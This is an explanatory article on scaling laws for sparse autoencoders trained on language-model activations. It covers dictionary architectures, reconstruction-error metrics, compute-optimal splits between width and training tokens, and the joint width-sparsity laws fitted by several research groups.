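# Scaling Laws for Sparse Dictionaries of Neural Network Activations

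## What sparse dictionaries are and how their error is measured

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned from a neural network's internal activations, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use these dictionaries to break activations into pieces that a person may be able to understand. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Scaling laws for sparse dictionaries are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate the approximation error to the number of directions in the dictionary, the number used for each activation, and the amount of training data and compute.

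The method is older than language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. The scale has since grown. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes training dictionaries on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took under an hour on one graphics processor. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a dictionary of 16 million directions, trained at OpenAI on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

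### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it produces a list of d numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. The length d is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. To get training data for a dictionary, researchers run the model, called the subject model, over a large body of text and save the vectors from one place inside it. Most work on scaling uses the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The alternatives are the outputs of the attention blocks and the MLP blocks, which together make up the layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries at all three places in every layer of two Qwen3 models.

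The d numbers mostly can't be interpreted one at a time, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard explanation combines two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took as the starting point for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space, called features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and their overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active on any one token. If this is right, a good dictionary has to be much wider than d, and nobody can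 say in advance how much wider. Tom Henighan, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), allowed that the superposition hypothesis may well be false but argued that it could still be useful.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE is a two-layer network. The encoder turns an activation vector x into n numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation x̂ of the original. In the notation of Gao and colleagues:

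z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc is an n × d weight matrix, W_dec is a d × n weight matrix, the b terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the n units is called a latent, and n is the width of the dictionary. Column i of W_dec is the direction of latent i, and z_i is its activation value, so x̂ is an offset plus the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their activation values.

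Many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, call latents "features". The two terms are worth distinguishing because a feature is something the subject model itself is presumed to use, and a latent may or may not match one.

In the original design, training minimizes the loss

ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the activation values. The penalty pushes most latents to zero. It also has a known side effect: it shrinks the values of the latents that ought to be active, which makes the reconstruction worse than it need be. Most later designs are attempts to get sparsity without that shrinkage. The main types are these:

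- ReLU with an L1 penalty: the design above.
- Gated: one part of the encoder selects the active latents and another estimates how strongly each is active.
- JumpReLU: every latent has its own learned threshold, values below it become zero and values above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
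- BatchTopK: for a batch of m tokens, the encoder keeps the m × k largest values in the whole batch, so k holds only on average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), who introduced it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, substitute a single global threshold after training.
- Transcoder: as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, it approximates the map from a component's input to its output, where an SAE reconstructs its own input.

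With TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents, k, directly. With the other types, the average number of non-zero latents per token, L0, results from training, and the researcher can adjust it only by trying different values of λ. In some cases, Anthropic's team found that training twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30%, even though it changed both the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%.

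### Normalized error and explained variance

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of the laziest possible guess, the mean activation x̄:

normalized MSE = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A normalized mean squared error (MSE) of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a value of one means it is no better than always guessing the mean activation. Explained variance (EV) is one minus the normalized MSE, so a normalized MSE of 0.2 is an EV of 80%. Some papers call normalized MSE the fraction of variance unexplained.

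A dictionary's error is hard to interpret without the number of active latents (L0), because dictionaries of the same width can have very different errors. Anthropic trained three dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, changing only λ. The normalized MSE was 0.095 at an L0 of about 82, 0.163 at 33, and 0.255 at 9.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) documents another problem with explained variance. Many language models produce a few enormous values in certain dimensions and at certain tokens, and these can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so its score is high even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant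 direction unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the error on everything else is roughly 1/(1 − w) times the reported error, or about 890 times in this case. When the error along the dominant direction is negligible, this multiple is constant, so a scaling law fitted to the reported error still gives the correct rate at which the error on the rest falls with width. The level of the reported error does depend on w, so EV figures from different subject models are hard to compare unless the researchers prepared the activations in the same way. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before training, which prevents a few huge vectors from dominating. Templeton and colleagues multiply the whole dataset by one constant, which leaves the imbalance in place.

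Another check is to replace x with x̂ inside the subject model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) classes this measure, along with sparsity and explained variance, as structural, meaning that it tests whether an SAE behaves as its training intended. All of these measures are proxies. *SAEBench* (2025) points out that nobody has ground-truth labels for a language model's features, so researchers optimize sparsity and fidelity instead. Doing well on these proxies doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a latent for every point in the space, and still be of no interest.

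A dictionary's width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop firing during training. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% dead latents in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which left around 12 million alive in the largest. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Dead latents use compute without reducing error, so a training recipe that leaves more latents dead at larger widths will make the benefit of width look smaller than it is.

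### What training costs

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate compute with a standard rule of thumb: six floating-point operations per weight per token. The forward pass accounts for two of these (a multiplication and an addition) and the gradients for the other four. Encoder and decoder together have 2nd weights, so training on T tokens costs about

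C ≈ 6 × 2nd × T = 12ndT

For a fixed subject model, the activation dimension d is constant, so training compute is proportional to the dictionary's width (its number of latents) times the number of training tokens. Training a TopK dictionary of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small with about 820 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Only k of the n latents are active, so most of the arithmetic is multiplication by zero, and Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips it. The encoder must still compute all n values to find the k largest, so compute remains proportional to n. This step accounts for a sixth of the original arithmetic, so the code can reduce compute by up to a factor of six.

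The formula leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) treats as a separate term. By the same rule of thumb, running the first half of Llama-3.1 8B over one token takes about 7 billion operations. Training a dictionary on the resulting vector takes about 0.8 billion at a width of 16,384 and 6.4 billion at 131,072. Researchers who store the activations can produce them once and use them to train many dictionaries.

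### A power law with a floor

The typical scaling law for width, with k held constant, has the form

L(n) = A n^(−a) + B

The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary removes, and the width exponent a sets how fast it falls as width grows. B is the floor, the error that would remain at any width. The first term alone is a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and adding B makes the line level off.

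Exponents for sparse dictionaries are small, so the removable error falls slowly as width grows. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a range of exponents for text embeddings that includes a = 0.16. At that value, doubling the width multiplies the removable error by 2^(−0.16) ≈ 0.895, a reduction of about 10%. Halving the removable error takes 2^(1/0.16) = 2^6.25 ≈ 76 times the width, and halving it again takes another factor of 76, or nearly 5,800 times the original width.

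The floor slows the fall in error further. Suppose the normalized MSE is 0.30, of which 0.20 is removable and 0.10 is floor. A dictionary 76 times as wide would bring it to 0.20, a reduction of a third. The first doubling would take the error from 0.30 to about 0.279, and a plain power law fitted to those two points would have an exponent of about 0.10 instead of 0.16. The exponent is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the floor, which is always an extrapolation because no run reaches it. Gao and colleagues were not sure that there should be a floor, but including one improved their fits substantially. O'Neill and colleagues did not include one. The law used by Koriagin and colleagues has an equivalent ceiling, which EV approaches from below, with one term lowering EV for limited width and another for limited data.

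### Loss at fixed compute, at convergence and at fixed tokens

Published plots of error against scale come from three different procedures, and exponents from one do not carry over to another.

A fixed-compute curve shows the lowest loss that any mix of width and training length reaches for a given compute C. Because C is proportional to nT, a wider dictionary gets fewer tokens at fixed C, and the compute-optimal choice lies between a dictionary that is too narrow and one that has barely trained. Templeton and colleagues used this kind of curve. More training would improve every dictionary on it. The loss in Anthropic's sweeps was the reconstruction error plus five times the L1 term, and Anthropic warns that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable.

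For a curve at convergence, researchers train a dictionary of each width until its loss stops improving. The width exponent and the floor should be estimated from this curve, because training length no longer affects the error, but the curve takes a lot of compute to produce. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge on GPT-4 activations grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width, so compute grows as n^1.65. With a width exponent of a = 0.16, halving the removable error would take 76 times the width and about 1,300 times the compute. They did not have enough compute to train their own 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, and left it out of the series.

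The third procedure trains every width on the same number of tokens. It is the simplest to run, but its results are the easiest to misinterpret because the wide dictionaries may be undertrained. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 16,000 to 128,000 on Llama-3.1 8B at several token budgets. The best EV rose by 3.4 percentage points from the narrowest to the widest at 128 million tokens, and by 6.7 points at 1.28 billion. Someone who saw only the results at 128 million tokens could mistake the flattening for an error floor.

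### What the laws are for

Scaling laws for sparse dictionaries are mostly used for planning. Training a large dictionary takes so much compute that nobody wants to do it twice. Templeton and colleagues therefore asked how much additional compute improves the result and how to divide it between width and training steps. They ran a sweep of smaller dictionaries, used the fitted trends to set the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent run, and extrapolated a similar trend to narrow down its learning rate.

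The other use is to estimate how much of a model a dictionary can capture at all. Templeton's three dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle-layer activations. Wider dictionaries might explain the rest, or SAEs of this kind might leave part of it unexplained at any width. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a series of training runs at different widths.

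## Compute sweeps and the split between width and training tokens

Anyone who trains a large dictionary has to decide how wide to make it and how many tokens to train it on. On a fixed compute budget, doubling one means halving the other. A compute sweep finds the best split at several small budgets, and the trend across those budgets guides the choice for a large run.

### How a sweep finds the best split

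The method comes from language-model pretraining, where Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that each compute budget has an optimal model size, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022 how to divide compute between model size and training text. For sparse dictionaries it goes like this:

1. Train dictionaries of many widths on activations from one place in one subject model, and record each one's loss at many points during training.
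2. Convert every recorded point to compute with C = 12ndT and plot loss against C. Each width gives a curve that falls and then flattens. Narrow dictionaries have the lowest loss at small budgets, and wider ones overtake them as the budget grows.
3. At each of a series of budgets, find the lowest loss that any width reaches, and note the width n* and the number of tokens T* that reach it. These lowest points form the compute-optimal frontier.
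4. Fit power laws to the frontier: the loss as a function of C, n* ∝ C^p and T* ∝ C^q. Because C is proportional to nT, p and q must add up to 1.

If the compute budget grows 100-fold and p is 0.5, the dictionary should be 10 times as wide and trained on 10 times as many tokens. If p is 0.55, it should be 12.6 times as wide and trained on 7.9 times as many tokens.

The learning-rate schedule affects how many runs the sweep needs. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the procedure to ordinary networks, keeps the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so one long run also gives the loss at every shorter token budget. If the learning rate decays towards the end of training, each budget needs its own run, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run lacks the improvement that the decay brings. The paper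 also averages five random seeds per model and drops the smallest and largest models from the fit.

A little calculus shows where p and q come from. Suppose the loss is a floor plus one term for limited width and another for limited data:

L = E + A n^(−α) + B T^(−β)

With nT fixed, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in width would reduce it as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so αA n^(−α) = βB T^(−β). This gives p = β/(α + β) and q = α/(α + β), and the removable loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)). The exponent αβ/(α + β) is always smaller than both α and β. When α and β are equal, it is half of either, so a curve of loss against compute looks much flatter than a curve of loss against width, even for the same dictionaries.

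### Anthropic's sweeps

In April 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a sweep over width and training steps for dictionaries trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They judged each dictionary by its training loss. Because that loss depends on a chosen weight for the L1 penalty, they also tried other weights, as well as combinations of error and L0, and found qualitatively similar results.

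A sweep like this needs a training recipe that works at every width. With the recipe Anthropic published in 2023, very wide dictionaries often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents, so a sweep would have suggested that extra width was harmful. With the 2024 recipe, the loss fell consistently as the team widened the dictionary to several million latents.

Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet a month later. They trained each dictionary on fresh data throughout, so the number of steps also measured the amount of data. They found that:

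- with the best choice of width and steps at each budget, the loss fell approximately as a power of compute;
- the best width and the best number of steps also grew approximately as powers of compute;
- the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, though the team warned that this might change at larger budgets.

The exponent p above was somewhat more than 0.5. This is useful as a direction, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a more precise value or check the number, because the company treats Claude 3 Sonnet's size as confidential and left the units off the plots.

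The team kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed during this sweep. They then varied the learning rate at the optimal width and step count for several compute budgets. The best learning rate fell with compute, approximately as a power law. Tuning in two stages takes much less compute than a three-way grid, but if wide dictionaries need lower learning rates than narrow ones, any single rate puts some widths at a disadvantage and shifts the apparent best split. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change the trends. They also expected the details to depend on the subject model and the layer. Each of Anthropic's two sweeps covers one layer of one model, so neither shows how large those differences are.

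Dead latents are another reason to be careful with the extrapolation, because their share rose steeply with width in Templeton's dictionaries. If most dictionaries in the sweep were narrow enough to have few dead latents, the fitted trend could not have accounted for the compute that the 34-million-latent run used on latents that never fired. Accounting for that compute might have led to a narrower dictionary and longer training.

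The approach was developed on ReLU dictionaries, but Anthropic kept using it after switching to JumpReLU. In January 2025, it was still using scaling laws to set the learning rate and the number of training steps.

### OpenAI's compute law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure with TopK dictionaries, on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. With no sparsity penalty, their loss is just the normalized MSE. They published the fitted numbers:

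L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Here C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The sweep covered values of C from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, with dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to ten million latents. The smallest dictionaries did not fit the trend.

At C = 10⁻⁶, the removable term is 0.056 × 10^0.504 ≈ 0.179, and the formula gives a normalized MSE of about 0.27. At C = 10⁻⁵, the removable term is about 0.147 and the total is about 0.24, of which the floor of 0.09 makes up 38%. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the predicted error by 12% and the removable term by 18%. Halving the removable term takes 2^(1/0.084) ≈ 3,800 times the compute.

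The constants also depend on the training recipe. To spread the work over many processors, Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, where other groups typically used 2,048 or 4,096. A run of a billion tokens then has about 7,600 updates, compared with 244,000 at a batch size of 4,096. They report that batch size and gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, both substantially affect L(C) but make little difference to the loss of dictionaries trained to convergence. They needed clipping to keep the GPT-4 runs stable at high learning rates. A different batch size is therefore likely to give a different compute curve, even for the same subject model and layer.

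### The cost of training to convergence

Training for a compute-optimal dictionary stops before convergence, at the point where extra width would be a better use of the remaining compute. Training to convergence takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens required grows approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the dictionary's width.

Going from 1 million to 16 million latents at the GPT-4 rate takes 16^0.65 ≈ 6 times the tokens. Each token takes 16 times as much compute to process, so total compute rises by a factor of 16^1.65 ≈ 97, or about 84 with the GPT-2 exponent. Under an even compute-optimal split, width and tokens would grow by the same factor, so 97 times the compute would allow a dictionary only about 10 times as wide.

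These exponents are rough. Gao and colleagues call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4. The number of tokens to convergence also depends on the learning rate, and they tested only a coarse set of rates. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens. The width that took longest needed 7.9 billion tokens at the lowest learning rate and 2.0 billion at the highest.

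The same experiments produced two rules for the learning rate. First, the highest rate at which training still converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary of 16 million latents can use only a quarter of the rate that a dictionary of 1 million can. Second, the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a compute-limited run. The first rule is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the best learning rate falls as the compute budget grows, since larger budgets go with wider dictionaries. It is also a reason to doubt sweeps that use one learning rate at every width.

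If T grows as n^0.65, the number of tokens per latent shrinks as n^(−0.35), so a tenfold drop takes about 720 times the width. With k fixed, the average latent in the 16-million dictionary is active on only 38% as many training tokens as the average latent in the 1-million one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rule for tokens must break at some width, because latents would eventually have to learn their directions from almost no examples. They note one small exception, which is that an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their initialization would be optimal before any training, because every activation would have some random direction close to it. In principle the exponent could therefore stay very slightly below 1, but they don't expect this to matter at realistic widths because the effect sets in so slowly.

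Few public dictionaries follow even the slower-growing token budget. Gemma Scope is a collection of JumpReLU dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), the dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with 1 million on 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens was enough for 16,000 latents, the n^0.65 rule implies that the 524,000-latent dictionaries needed about 38 billion and got roughly a fifth of that, while the 1-million-latent dictionaries needed about 60 billion and got roughly a quarter. These shares are only indicative, because Gao's rule comes from a different dictionary type and subject model. Still, a width exponent fitted to this collection partly reflects the training schedule, and *The Geometric Wall* gives this caveat for its own fits.

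### The split implied by a newer law

Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all with k = 32, covering four widths and three token budgets. In three pairs of configurations, one dictionary has twice the width and the other twice the training tokens, so both take the same compute to train and the two splits can be compared directly.

| Relative training compute | Narrower dictionary, 1.28 billion tokens | Best EV | Wider dictionary, 640 million tokens | Best EV |
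|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 latents | 65.3% | 32,000 latents | 68.0% |
| 2 | 32,000 latents | 68.1% | 64,000 latents | 70.0% |
| 4 | 64,000 latents | 70.3% | 128,000 latents | 71.1% |

The wider dictionary explained more variance in every pair, although the gap shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.8. A dictionary can also be too wide for the number of tokens it is trained on. With 128,000 latents and only 128 million tokens, the best EV was 67.3%, lower than the 68.0% of the 32,000-latent dictionary in the first row, which took only 25% more compute to train.

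Their fit of the additive law gives α = 0.486 for width and β = 0.477 for data. For training on fresh activations, this implies an almost even split, with p ≈ 0.495 and q ≈ 0.505. The optimum is about 1,900 tokens per latent, or roughly 250 million tokens for 128,000 latents. This ratio is probably too low, because the law overestimates EV for undertrained wide dictionaries, which shifts the optimum toward more width and less training. For the run with 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens, the law predicts an EV about 1.2 points higher than measured. Koriagin and colleagues likewise found that a law fitted to the three narrower widths predicted the 128,000-latent dictionary well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately at smaller budgets.

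The difference between an even split and Anthropic's "somewhat more quickly" is small enough that it could come from the subject model, the dictionary type or the learning rate. But an even split conflicts with Gao's rule for convergence if both trends continue indefinitely. Under an even split, the compute-optimal number of tokens grows in proportion to n. The number needed for convergence grows only as n^0.65, so the compute-optimal number would eventually exceed it. Training past convergence gains nothing, so one of the two trends must eventually change, and Gao and colleagues already expected theirs to.

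The loss exponents differ much more. Koriagin's α and β imply that the removable error falls as C^(−0.24), an exponent almost three times the one in Gao's formula. Much of the gap may come from the error floor, since fits with a higher floor tend to have a larger exponent. In Koriagin's fit, EV can reach at most 76%, so the floor is 24% of the variance, compared with 9% in Gao's.

These calculations count only the compute used to train the dictionary. Running the subject model afresh for every token adds to the compute per token, which favors a wider dictionary and fewer tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B, an eightfold increase in width, from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, then raises total compute per token by only about 70%. Storing and reusing activations removes most of this effect.

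### Whether error is comparable across widths

Gao and colleagues published a compute-optimal law but called the approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. People want a language model for its predictions, so prediction loss is a reasonable basis for choosing its size. Researchers train a dictionary to get its latents and don't need its reconstructions, because they already have the original activations. A wider dictionary also has an easier task, because it can pass more information through the same number of active latents.

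Specifying which 32 of 1 million latents are active takes about 522 bits, compared with about 650 bits for 16 million latents, because each active latent's identity carries four more bits. The wider dictionary could therefore reach a lower error without capturing anything more meaningful in the subject model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers one way this could happen, in which additional latents cover a common curved structure more finely instead of picking up rarer features.

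The compute-optimal choice is still a reasonable guide. Researchers have to pick some width, and comparing loss at fixed compute at least takes into account that every added latent means fewer training tokens. Training every dictionary to convergence doesn't remove the problem either, because the wider one still has the looser bottleneck. Templeton and colleagues also found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, fewer active latents per token and fewer dead ones. But they had little confidence that their loss was the best proxy, and Lindsey and colleagues warned that the link between loss and usefulness might break down at large enough scale.

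The objection doesn't apply to comparisons of two training recipes at the same n and k. It matters most for the choice of width, but near the optimum that choice has little effect on the loss. For the budget in the table's first row, the optimum under Koriagin's law is about 100,000 latents and 200 million tokens. Halving the width and doubling the tokens lowers the predicted EV by only about 0.4 percentage points. Gao and colleagues recommend a token budget between the compute-optimal one and convergence, and by this estimate a moderate step in that direction would reduce reconstruction quality very little.

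## Width and sparsity sweeps run to convergence

When researchers train every dictionary until its loss stops improving, the error still depends on the width n and the number of active latents k. Gao and colleagues varied both for TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 activations and fitted a single formula to the results. TopK suits this sweep because k stays constant as the width changes, whereas under a sparsity penalty L0 tends to shift with the width.

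### The joint law

The formula for the normalized MSE at convergence is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (Here α is only a constant, unlike the α in the law for width and data.) The first exponential is the removable error and the second is the floor. Collecting the terms gives the familiar power law with a floor, except that all three of its constants now depend on k:

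L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−a(k)) + B(k)

A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26

a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

The six coefficients do the following:

- α and β_k set A(k), the scale of the removable error. A(k) grows with k, which looks as if more active latents make things worse. But at any width above about 490 latents, the interaction term outweighs this, and the removable error falls as k rises.
- β_n gives the effect of width when k = 1, which is very small.
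- γ is the interaction between width and sparsity. Because it is negative, width helps more when more latents are active: each doubling of k adds about 0.03 to the width exponent.
- ζ and η set the floor, which falls by about 6% each time k doubles.

| k | Width exponent | Widening that halves the removable error | Floor | Normalized MSE at 131,072 latents | Normalized MSE at 16.8 million latents |
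|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 71-fold | 0.199 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 46-fold | 0.192 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 23-fold | 0.177 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, going from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. The larger dictionary is 128 times as wide and takes about 3,000 times the compute to train, if the number of tokens to convergence grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Two thirds of the remaining error is a floor that adding more latents would not remove.

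Raising k from 32 to 128 at 131,072 latents lowers the error to 0.34. Getting the same improvement at k = 32 would take a dictionary about 19 times as wide, with 2.4 million latents, and about 125 times the compute. Raising k adds little compute per token, but anyone interpreting a single activation has to look at 128 latents instead of 32.

These numbers are approximate. Rounding in the published coefficients alone can change the calculated errors by about 0.01. The values for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, since Gao's dictionary of that size never converged. Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens. They found that tokens later in the context are harder to reconstruct, so the same dictionaries would probably have higher errors on longer texts.

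### Limits at large and small k

The law holds only when k is far below the activation dimension d. A dictionary that contains every coordinate axis and its opposite has only 2d latents, but can reproduce any activation exactly with at most d of them active. The lowest possible error must therefore reach zero by k = d, but the fitted floor is still 0.15 at k = 1,000.

In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends began to break down around k = 256 and had clearly broken down by k = 512. At k = 512, extra width reduced the error much less than at smaller k, and many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a dictionary resembles principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that explain the most variance and uses them for every input.

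The formula also fails in the opposite limit. An infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the formula gives it a normalized MSE of 0.27. The floor therefore describes error well over the widths that Gao and colleagues trained, but it can't be a strict lower bound for every possible dictionary.

Together, these limits mean that k can't be chosen by minimizing the error predicted by the law. For a fixed width, the largest k always gives the lowest error, but the resulting dense code is no easier to interpret than the original activation. Minimizing the number of active latents at a fixed error instead leads towards k = 1 and a dictionary that memorizes activations without explaining them.

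The k in the scaling law is the number of latents kept during training. Gao and colleagues tested trained dictionaries with larger values of k. As k increased, the error improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse. Training on a weighted sum of the losses at k and 4k fixed this but slightly raised the error at k itself. Without such a change, each value of k in the law requires training a new dictionary.

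### Replications and newer fits

O'Neill and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text embeddings, each of which summarizes a whole text in a single vector. They used an OpenAI embedding model to convert 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts into vectors of 1,536 numbers, then trained separate TopK dictionaries on each collection, with widths from 3,072 to 12,288. For each k, they fitted a power law in width with no floor.

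| k | Exponent from Gao's GPT-4 formula | Astrophysics embeddings | Machine-learning embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The exponent rises with k throughout the machine-learning series. In the astrophysics series it drops back at k = 128, possibly because of one poor run. The error at that k rose from 0.1033 to 0.1048 when the width increased from 4,608 to 6,144. Raising k also reduced the error more than adding width did, as in Gao's formula. On the machine-learning abstracts, doubling k from 16 to 32 at the smallest width lowered the normalized MSE from 0.228 to 0.183, while quadrupling the width at k = 16 lowered it only to 0.190.

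The exponents agree less well than they appear to in the table, because Gao's formula has a floor and O'Neill's fits don't. A plain power law fitted to Gao's formula over O'Neill's widths would have an exponent of about 0.10 at k = 32 and 0.14 at k = 128. By this measure, error falls somewhat faster with width for the embeddings than for GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues also trained every dictionary for about 13,200 steps, whatever its width, instead of testing for convergence. The replication therefore supports the interaction between width and k, but provides little evidence about the exact exponents or the floor.

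Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended Gao's formula to cover pruned dictionaries. They ranked the latents of a trained dictionary by mean squared activation, kept only the first g, and reduced k in the same proportion. Their formula adds two terms, one in ln g and one in ln k times ln g. Fitted to TopK dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, the formula explained 97.8% of the variation in log error.

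When g = n, the dictionary is unpruned and the width exponent is 0.08 ln k − 0.27. This gives 0.06 at k = 64 and 0.12 at k = 128, each uncertain by about 0.05 because the coefficients are rounded. The exponent again rises with k, but both values are well below Gao's 0.19 and 0.22. Undertraining is a likely reason, since Peter and Søgaard used 50 million tokens, while Gao's dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion to converge. The different layer and subject model may also contribute.

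A third set of measurements comes from transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a method that sets one budget of active latents for the whole subject model and lets the split between layers vary. With an average of k = 10 active latents per layer, the share of variance left unexplained fell in proportion to n^(−0.16) as the number of latents, n, rose from 8,192 to 32,768. With n fixed at 32,768, it fell in proportion to k^(−0.13) as k rose from 5 to 20. Doubling n therefore reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling k reduced it by about 9%.

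For an ordinary SAE on GPT-4 in the same range, Gao's formula gives a similar exponent for k, about −0.14, but only about −0.07 for width. These are slopes of the total error, including the floor, so they are comparable with the plain power laws in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The transcoder sweeps vary one quantity at a time, so they can't test whether the width exponent depends on k.

Two other recent fits leave part of the joint law untested. Koriagin and colleagues kept k at 32, and their width exponent of 0.486 is three times what Gao's formula gives for that k, though their higher floor may explain part of the difference. *The Geometric Wall* refits the law separately for each layer of two Gemma 2 models, but could estimate a floor at only six layers because the others had too few widths. None of these studies repeats Gao's design of varying both n and k and training the dictionaries to convergence.

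### Choosing k by description length

Since reconstruction error can't determine k, researchers need another criterion. Gao and colleagues tried several measures of latent quality on GPT-2 small, and the measures disagreed:

- Simple explanations based on patterns of tokens fitted the latents better when k was small.
- The effects of removing a latent were concentrated on fewer output tokens when k was larger, until the trend reversed at k = 512.
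- On 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, the best single latent performed best at intermediate values of k.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a single criterion that penalizes both extremes. They imagine sending each activation to someone who already has the decoder. The sender must specify which latents are active and how strongly, so the message takes at most about

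L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits

where B is the number of bits for each activation value. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one with the shortest message. More active latents make the message longer, but so does a wider dictionary.

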